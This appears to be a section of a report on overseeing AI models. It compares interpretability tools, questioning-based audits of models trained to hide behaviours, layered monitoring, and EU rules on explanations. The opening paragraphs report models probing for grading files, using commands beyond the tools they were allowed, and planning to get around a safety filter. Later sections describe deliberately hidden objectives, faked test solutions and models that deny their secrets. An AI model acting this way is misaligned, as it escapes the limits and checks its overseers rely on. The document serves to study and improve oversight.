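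In one transcript found this way, the model searched the computer for files that might reveal how its work would be graded, and a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had only web browser tools but found a way to run other commands. A third exposed a bug of Anthropic's that had left the model without a tool for deleting files, though its task required deleting some. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it did so. The workaround succeeded, so a reviewer looking only at the result might have missed the risk of teaching a model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

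Anthropic corrected some of the training problems that this monitoring found, but never used the features as a direct training signal. Rewarding a model for keeping a "deception" feature inactive could teach it to deceive without activating that feature, much as penalties on a trace can teach a model not to mention its shortcuts there.

Similar monitoring of Opus 4.6 found genuine signs of evaluation awareness in about one in 1,000 training transcripts. The model usually also mentioned its suspicion in those transcripts, so a monitor reading the traces could have found most of them.

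### When a description of an activation is wrong

Descriptions of activations can be fluent but false, just like the explanations that users read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the verbaliser's descriptions against text whose contents they knew. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Its claims about the general theme were correct more often than its claims about names or quotations. It made false claims at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce.

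The researchers found two imperfect ways to judge whether a claim in a description was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test was too unreliable to settle individual cases. They recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes and confirming any important conclusion by another method.

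These checks cover claims about the text, such as whether a passage names a king, but not claims about the model's thinking, such as whether it wants to mislead a grader, because there is no original to compare those with. The initial training may even encourage such claims. Its summaries came from a model that had to imagine what another model was thinking, and the researchers say their prompt for it "deliberately leads the witness".

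Internal tools can also give results that appear to conflict about a model's intent. When a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model agreed with the block, then planned to get around it by leaving a place for the user to add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion itself, not a belief that it was wrong. That reading is reasonable, but an investigator who had only the features could easily have judged the model more harshly.

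Verbalisers may also be unable to report some information. A model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even though a probe could detect it. But verbalisers may pick up information stored in patterns too complex for a probe.

### Faults that the audits could miss

A thorough audit can still miss a goal that affects the model only in certain situations. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says this work would likely, but not certainly, have caught a harmful goal that was active in many situations. The company didn't think it likely to catch one that stayed inactive in the situations studied. Researchers still have to choose the right prompts, because a tool can only read what the model computes in the runs they examine. The financial adviser model that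 favours one bank except when it suspects a test might show no favouritism in an audit conversation, although its activations might reveal the suspicion.

Most of this evidence also comes from Anthropic, which built the models, chose the transcripts, trained the tools and interpreted the results. Some of the findings concern early versions that it never released. Anthropic reports results that reflect badly on its models, and it often checked one tool against another, but outsiders can't rerun the Mythos Preview analysis without access to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and several autoencoders for open-weight models, so other researchers can test the method on those models. Even then, they can't tell how much a tool misses unless they already know what a model is hiding.

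## Controlled tests of internal tools against questioning the model

Tests on model organisms can show how much an internal tool misses, because the researchers know what they hid in them. In most of these tests, skilful questioning has found more than reading activations has. Internal tools have done better mainly when the model's account of itself was missing or false.

A high success rate doesn't prove that an internal tool was useful, since asking the model directly might have produced the same answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. To avoid it, researchers have to compare the tool with questioning that uses the same number of queries, and control how much the model reveals when questioned.

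### A limit on what a readout can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an internal tool can help someone predict a model's output. Let D be the investigator's record of queries and answers, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's readout, X a new input and Y the model's yes-or-no output on it. If A is the best accuracy anyone could achieve on new inputs with the information in brackets, then

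0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I is the conditional mutual information. It measures, in nats, how much the readout reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the record, the explanation and the new input. An output that is equally likely to be yes or no has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

The proof starts with someone who assigns probability η to the model answering yes. They guess the likelier answer, so their accuracy is ½ plus the average distance of η from ½. The readout changes η to η′, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits each change to √(½ KL), where KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The average of KL is I, and an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so accuracy can rise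 by at most √(½ I).

For example, suppose the record and the explanation suggest a 60% chance of "yes". The readout raises this to 80% half the time and lowers it to 40% the other half. The best possible accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, because "no" becomes the better guess when the chance of "yes" falls to 40%. The readout carries about 0.086 nats of information, so the formula allows a gain of up to 21 points. If the readout only moved the probability to 70% or 50%, the formula would still allow a gain of ten points, but accuracy wouldn't rise, because "yes" would always be at least as good a guess as "no".

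The result shows that a readout can't improve the best possible prediction if the record and the explanation already contain everything it reveals about the output. Finding out how much a real tool reveals takes an experiment. A real investigator might also gain from a readout that contains nothing new, because it draws attention to a pattern they had overlooked in the record, or gain nothing from an informative readout because they can't interpret it.

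The limit also applies only to predicting outputs. Two motives that always produce the same output are equivalent by this measure, even if a developer would need to correct them differently.

### Models with known rules

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions. Each copy learned its own rule for when to buy a car, choose a film or break a safety policy. Every input listed ten facts, such as a car's brand, colour and price, and the rule depended on one to four of them.

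A third of the models learned to follow each decision with the true reason, for instance that the answer was yes because oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. Another third learned to give a false reason, based only on facts that the rule didn't use. The rest learned to decide without explaining.

As the investigator, GPT-5.1 saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and worked out a rule. GPT-4.1 then used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. To ask the model for its reason, the researchers started its reply with the decision and the word "because", then let it continue.

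Two of the internal tools use gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for yes over no would change if the numbers representing each fact changed slightly. Relevance patching refines this method. The logit lens converts activations from an intermediate layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Circuit tracing produces attribution graphs like those Anthropic used to explain the misreported tool result.

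The table gives the investigator's accuracy. The last row is for a simple program that was programmed with the fact that the rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. It took a majority vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions.

| Information added to the ten decisions | True explanations | False explanations | No explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
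| Model's own explanation | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.6% | 77.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 75.5% | 74.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Program that assumed a decision tree | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.1% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them raised accuracy by 8.8 points, compared with 6.4 for relevance patching, the best internal method. The difference may be due to chance, since each figure has a 90% margin of error of about two points. But asking might have done better if the researchers hadn't cut off each explanation after ten tokens, which is probably too short for a reason that lists three or four facts.

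When explanations were false, asking the model lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, while relevance patching raised it by 3.7. The false explanations misled the investigator, whose rules mentioned the irrelevant facts more often than chance. An investigator who has to pick one method usually doesn't know whether the model's explanations are true. On these figures, asking gives higher average accuracy only if more than 70% of the models explain themselves truthfully.

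Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens stayed within about a point of the baseline. Zhong and colleagues say the same of circuit tracing, although in their results it scored 2.3 points below the baseline for the truthful models. Its output was so long that they had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.1 to read, so GPT-5.1's limits may partly explain the lower score.

The investigator received either the model's explanation or a tool's readout, never both, so the results don't show whether relevance patching would have added anything to a truthful explanation.

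Some of the benefit of relevance patching may also have come from better use of the ten decisions. With false explanations, the program that assumed a decision tree reached 78.5% without reading any activations, almost the same as relevance patching. But unlike the main investigator, this program was given the form of the rule, and it scored about three points lower than relevance patching for the other two kinds of model.

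The investigator couldn't choose its inputs either. An investigator that could choose them could learn much of what a gradient reveals by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the decision changed. Consistent with this, relevance patching helped most when evidence was scarce. When the investigator had only three decisions to study, patching beat the baseline by about ten points for models with false explanations or none, and the lead shrank as the number of decisions grew.

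### Why most of the readouts didn't help

Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in 80 of the car-buying models. Each tool scored every fact, and the researchers first calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which fact was scored, such as brand or colour. They then added to the analysis the fact's value, such as BMW, and finally whether the fact was part of the model's rule.

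| Method | Which fact it was | Added by its value | Added by its role in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A model that reads "BMW" has to represent the brand whether or not the brand matters to its decision. The logit lens mostly picked up such representations, so some facts got high scores in every model. Gradients measure how the decision responds to each fact, so their scores depended much more on the rule. The version of the sparse autoencoder in the main comparison didn't favour particular facts, but its scores didn't depend on the rule.

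The analysis covers only five facts in one task and leaves out circuit tracing. Still, it gives a plausible reason why an accurate readout can be useless to an investigator. For example, a feature for an applicant's ethnicity would be active in both a fair and a biased CV-screening model if both had processed the name.

Relevance patching had a much larger advantage in identifying the right facts than in predicting the model's decisions. For models without explanation training, it beat the baseline by 16.8 points on a measure that combines how many of the true facts an investigator found and how many false ones it avoided. Its lead in prediction accuracy was only 4.7 points, because predicting a decision also requires the exact thresholds, such as the price above which a model refuses to buy.

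Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve the investigator. Claude Code tested 78 versions over about 25 hours, for roughly $600. The best version scored only one or two points higher than relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error, and Claude Code found no new kind of internal evidence that helped.

### Investigators who can hold a conversation

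The investigator in Pando had ten fixed examples, while Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the one in *AuditBench* much more freedom. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, covering 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

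The researchers trained each behaviour into four models. They taught it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the scores don't measure false alarms.

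The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additions were three techniques that make a model write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, the model continues a passage with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, it completes a reply that the investigator has started.

These methods added nothing when the agent had to use them unaided, partly because it used them badly or not at all. When a second model generated a varied set of prompts for each method, success rose to 58.0% with text completion (a gain of 22.5 points), 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, since tool outputs didn't count towards the agent's 25,000-token limit.

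Internal tools were less useful, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows the average change for five tools, compared with ordinary chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than one point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
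| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The average effect was close to zero. But one of the five tools, which steered models towards honesty, did far more harm than the rest, cutting success to 22.3%. The other four averaged a gain of about three points. The negative figures may also be partly due to chance, because the comparison rate for each kind of model comes from 224 runs and has a sampling error of up to about three points.

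Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit, and the agent spent its time investigating these false leads.

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask the right questions. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, but in 15 with prefilling using generated prompts.

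No internal tool helped the agent with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. In user sampling, the model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession. The tools that described activations used activations from 50 generic prompts, which were unlikely to include the situation that triggered the favouritism.

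Sheshadri and colleagues also found cases in which the agent failed to use good evidence from a tool. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-competition problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind current models, and a more capable one might do better with the same evidence.

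### Secrets and hidden objectives

Questioning also did best in tests by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). They trained models to use a secret while denying they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man). A smaller AI model then had to guess the secret.

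The models usually refused to reveal their secrets when the researchers asked directly. Prefilling and user sampling got around these refusals and let the investigator identify the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Reading activations also improved on using the model's reply alone for these two secrets, but by less. Almost no method recovered the secret word when the researchers asked about it directly, though prefilling worked better when they asked for the word in another language.

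The researchers also ran the same tools on the original models, before the training that added the secrets, and gave those readouts to the investigator. The investigator's success didn't improve, except slightly for the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This strengthens the evidence for internal tools, because it indicates that the useful evidence came from the secret and not from the tools' general description of the conversation.

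Human specialists have also taken part in these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to estimate how much any one tool helped. In another game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who had access only to inputs and outputs couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

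Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model from the 2025 game to test their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The model had learned from invented documents that systems that score AI answers share 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. To win, an AI agent had to establish that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

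Agents with the autoencoder could do this without searching the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Agents that could search all the training data also succeeded more often with the autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder gave no reliable gain in either case because it revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

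The natural language autoencoder didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training. Those agents quickly found the invented documents. Agents with access to all the data did worse. They tended to search the later stages, which didn't contain the documents.

This is the best evidence from any of the auditing games that reading activations helps auditors, but the test favoured the tool in several ways. One is that the researchers started the autoencoder from a copy of the model they were auditing, so it already had some knowledge of the invented documents. Some of its success may have come from drawing out that knowledge, which is closer to questioning the model than to measuring its activations.

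The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read. The outputs of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not their common source. The researchers changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

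### Predicting the causes of ordinary behaviour

Real models also do odd things that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues collected such behaviours and tested whether internal tools help explain them. An AI predictor read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, such as renaming the inputs "max" and "min", then estimated the probability that the change would alter the model's behaviour. The researchers had already measured the effect of each change by making it and running the model 30 times.

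The predictor could also send up to five requests to one of three tools that read activations. The table shows the results for 1,294 proposed changes to prompts for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a change that mattered than to one that didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
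|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. Opus's results stayed the same when it could make more requests or see more activations. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings didn't help either.

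Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder changed many of Opus's predictions without making them more accurate overall. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on changes that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on changes that didn't. Its d′, the measure used earlier for people, went from about 1.26 to 1.21, while its response bias shifted, making it less likely to predict that a change would matter. Explanations also shifted the response bias of lay people judging moles.

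One reason is that the descriptions usually mentioned the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 changes that did matter. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the website Twitch. Gemma looked up the goals of a streamer called "xqc", whom the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of another tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter.

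The tools sometimes helped the predictor. Gemma once explained a piece of automatically reconstructed code as a trick to stop a compiler (the software that turns code into a working program) from optimising it. The descriptions repeated that phrase but never mentioned that the code was reconstructed. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the explanation and would give it even without the surrounding code.

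Internal tools might still be useful for generating ideas to test. But Karvonen and colleagues found that models could often do this from a description of the behaviour alone. They described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated, including the replies in the wrong language, and asked two older Claude models for possible causes. The cause found with the internal tool was among the first three suggestions at least 60% of the time. For the replies in the wrong language, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts.

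The researchers acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to answer the prediction test's questions, because anyone who can run the model can make the change and see what happens. Tools matter more for questions that changing the prompt can't settle, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested affected a decision. Poor results on questions with known answers are a reason to be cautious about using the tools on those harder questions, but they don't prove that the tools fail there.

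### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Training a model organism to have one odd behaviour may make that behaviour unusually easy or hard to find. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an early draft, in which they trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made internal tools look unrealistically effective for the model with the secret word. They then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation and repeated the tests.

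According to Karvonen and colleagues, this kind of artefact may explain why tools that succeed in auditing games did not help with ordinary behaviour. A planted secret often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, such as the name of an input, and it doesn't seem out of place because a model is expected to represent what it has just read.

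Poor training can also put internal tools at a disadvantage. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the car-buying models from Pando. The models still made the right decisions, but they had become worse at conversation, and another AI could easily tell their written reasoning from the original model's. In one example, a model gave no reason when asked for one.

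Wang and colleagues retrained these models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. This restored much of what the models had lost. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. Changes in those abilities accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens's results changed. Some of its poor results in Pando may therefore have come from damage to the models.

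Wang and colleagues then built a more realistic set of 163 models with biases in medical decisions. Some favoured diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained the models only on answers, so any reasoning the models wrote came from abilities they already had. An AI auditor questioned each model, and another model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

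All three internal tools improved the auditor's score for racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the score for age bias by 0.21 points. Questioning worked best on models that openly used the bias in their written reasoning. The correlation between how often they did so and the auditor's success was 0.79. The same pattern appeared in Pando, but here nobody had trained the models to explain themselves truthfully or falsely.

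If damaged models were the main reason for the disappointing results, internal tools should have revealed more in the models that stayed closest to the original. This was true for racial bias, where models with better medical accuracy showed more signs of the bias in both their activations and their reasoning. But for gender bias, models that kept more of their conversational ability showed fewer signs of the bias in their activations. These are correlations, so they don't establish that closeness to the original model caused these differences.

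The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact uplift in any one test, since a different training method can change which tools work. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the poor results as a whole, because sparse autoencoders also failed to help with ordinary behaviour that nobody had planted. But none of these tests covers a highly capable model that developed a hidden objective during normal training and concealed it well. Such a model might reveal less under questioning, and its objective might also be harder to recognise in its activations.

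### Why these scores can't be compared with those of users

Most of the investigators in these tests were AI agents, and the rest were specialists. None was an ordinary user reading an explanation, so the 81.8% for asking the model in Pando isn't comparable with the 60.4% for reading a full trace in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues.

The tasks also differed, in that the investigator in Pando had to predict a model's decisions, while the exam participants had to judge whether an answer was right. If a model truthfully explains that it rejects every black car, an investigator can predict its decision on any black car, but the explanation doesn't show whether any of those cars was a good buy.

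Questioning in these tests also went well beyond what most users can do. The agent that reached 35.5% in AuditBench used ordinary chat, which is roughly what a user has, but few users would question a model so persistently. The methods that exceeded 50% needed a second model to write prompts and an interface that let the investigator begin the model's reply, have the model write the user's messages, or drop the chat format.

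## Which layer should carry which safety burden

No experiment has yet compared users, trace monitors, internal tools and outside auditors on the same faults, so any division of the work between them has to rest on what each can see and do. Users are best placed to catch wrong answers they can check and actions they didn't want. Developers are best placed to catch misconduct and search for hidden objectives, because they hold the records and can retrain the model. Outside auditors can contribute most by testing for undisclosed bias and checking developers' claims about their own models.

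### Who can catch which fault

An overseer needs evidence of a fault, and many cases if the fault is rare or subtle. They also need time to act before harm occurs and a reason to report what they find. The table summarises how each overseer fares with the four faults.

| Fault | User | Trace monitor | Internal tools | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Strong if they can check it, and in time to reject it | Weak without a correct answer to compare | Little evidence of a benefit | Can measure error rates but can't stop a single error |
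| Undisclosed influence | Weak, because they see one case | Weak if the trace omits the influence | Some promise | Strong, because they can test many altered inputs |
| Misconduct during a task | Knows what they asked for but may not see the steps | Strong if it also reads actions | Can add evidence of a motive | Usually too late, but can test the monitor |
| Hidden objective | Very weak | Weak if the model doesn't write about it | Can provide leads, with an unknown miss rate | Needs access to the model's internals and training data |

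A user who can check an answer can reject it immediately. They may know facts that nobody else does, such as that a recommended supplier closed last week. A monitor covers far more answers, but there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. If users can't check the answers, the organisation supplying the system would do better to give them sources or have a specialist check the most important ones.

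People with a strong reason to report an undisclosed influence often have little evidence of it. A rejected job applicant, for example, sees only one decision. The employer could test whether changing applicants' names affects its decisions, but it has a reason not to, because a finding of bias could lead to a lawsuit. Amendments to EU law in 2026 allow companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when strictly necessary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the new provision doesn't require them to look. An outside auditor has less to lose by finding bias, provided the employer or developer doesn't control what the auditor publishes.

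Fast detection matters most for misconduct during a task. A monitor that reads an agent's trace and actions can alert staff while the agent is still working, whereas an auditor may arrive months later. Users may still notice actions they didn't want, so developers should make these easy to report and check whether the monitor flagged the same sessions.

Finding a hidden objective could require looking for patterns across many conversations, the model's activations and its training data. The developer has all three, but it has a commercial incentive to fix a serious fault without announcing it. That is a good reason to let someone outside the company repeat at least part of the search.

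### Layers that miss the same faults

A second layer adds protection only when it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose users miss 54% of errors, as they did with the full trace in the exam experiment, and an automated monitor misses 20%. If the monitor is equally likely to catch an error whether or not users missed it, both will miss 0.54 × 0.20, or 10.8%, of errors.

In practice, the two may tend to miss the same errors. If p and q are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

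P(both miss) = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

When the misses are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. When ρ is 0.3, the second term is 0.3 × 0.199, or about 0.06, so 16.8% of errors get past both layers.

Out of 1,000 errors, the monitor misses 200. Users catch 92 of those 200 if their misses are independent of the monitor's, but only 32 if the correlation between the two is 0.3. At a correlation of about 0.46, users would catch none of them, so user checks would add nothing to the monitor.

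A shared source of information can produce this correlation. Suppose users and the monitor both read the trace, and one faulty answer in five has a misleading trace. For those answers, users miss 94% of the errors and the monitor misses 80%. For the others, they miss 44% and 5%. Their overall miss rates are still 54% and 20%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the share that both miss is

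0.2 × 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.150 + 0.018,

or 16.8%. About nine in ten of the errors that get past both layers come with misleading traces.

A second trace monitor with the same miss rates would reduce the 16.8% to 12.1%. A tool that didn't use the trace and missed half of all errors, regardless of what the trace contained, would reduce it to 8.4%. On these figures, a mediocre detector with a different source of evidence is more useful than another good one that reads the same text. This is a reason to develop activation probes even if they are less accurate than trace monitors, and for users to check an answer against an outside source instead of rereading the model's explanation. A summary of the trace isn't a separate source, because it leaves out whatever the trace leaves out.

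Users and monitors can catch different errors, because users know what they asked for. If users did better on the cases the monitor found hard, so that the correlation between their misses was −0.3, only about 4.8% of errors would get past both.

Adding a layer can also change how well the existing one works. If users check less carefully because they know a monitor is running, and miss 70% of errors instead of 54%, the two layers together will miss 14% of them even if their misses are independent.

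### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives much of the work of oversight to the organisations that use AI, which it calls "deployers". "Providers" are the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market. The Act's main oversight duties concern high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, education and access to essential services.

Article 13, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not require explanations to be faithful to the model's computation.

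Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them. It also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. This second requirement is modest, since there is little evidence that warnings alone help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

The same article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control. Even working separately, two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested face may well make the same mistake.

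Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to believe the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This reporting duty would give an employer a formal way to pass on evidence of a fault and make the developer more likely to hear about it.

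None of these three articles applied in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

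The amendments to the EU AI Act did not postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. People have this right when a deployer's decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments leave dates unchanged for duties they don't specifically address, so Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

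The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them don't apply yet. The exemption for systems already in service also seems to cover the whole Act, including this right, so a rejected applicant could have difficulty using it against a system in service today.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

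The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people some of these rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such decisions because of a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

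The EU's Court of Justice clarified that right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated them a poor risk. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much to disclose.

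The judgment comes closer than Article 13 of the AI Act to requiring faithfulness. If a bank's language model rejects a loan application and then writes a justification, that justification might not meet the standard. The bank could find out how changes in the applicant's data would have affected the decision by rerunning the application several times with, say, a higher income.

A correct answer to that question can still be incomplete. An employer might truthfully tell an applicant that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, without mentioning that a different name would have too.

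Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions people make based on an AI's output. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc shortly before the Act's adoption questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but argues that the new provision could still help protect people's rights.

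The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it, including Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to that article. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position isn't law, so the existing articles still apply.

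| Rule | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Providers make output interpretable and human oversight possible | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers assign competent overseers and report risks | Postponed to the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers explain individual decisions | Applies, but probably with little effect yet |
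| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisations explain solely automated decisions and let people contest them | Applies |

### Contesting a decision and catching a model's fault

Rights to an explanation mainly help people contest decisions about themselves. BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses from the Austrian Sozialministerium, says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

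A person can win such a challenge even if the model worked as intended. For example, a bank that gave its system an out-of-date income for an applicant can correct the figure and approve the loan.

A model can also have a serious fault that individual appeals barely correct. Suppose a recruitment model rejects 40% of applicants with certain names but would reject only 30% of them if their names were different. Out of 1,000 such applicants, it rejects 400, about 100 of them because of their names. None of the 400 can tell from their own case whether they are among the 100. If 5% of the 400 appeal and all succeed, the employer will reverse 20 rejections, about five of which resulted from the name. The other 95 or so name-based rejections will stand, and the model will treat the next 1,000 applicants the same way.

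If a developer or auditor finds and removes the bias, future applicants will benefit, but people the model has already rejected will still need a way to appeal. Comparing their appeals can also help find the bias. Twenty complaints from people with similar names would be a good reason to test whether names affect the model's decisions. An employer that handles each appeal separately could easily miss the pattern.

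### Human review as the last safeguard

The AI Act and the GDPR both use human review as a safeguard. The case for it is strongest when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. An official checking a decision to stop someone's benefits might know that the claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. A reviewer can also refuse to take an irreversible step, and can answer for the decision afterwards.

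Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they often make matters worse. It concludes that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies ask of them. The promise of human review can then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of showing that the system is fit for use. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their form of oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could review that case before the agency adopts the system.

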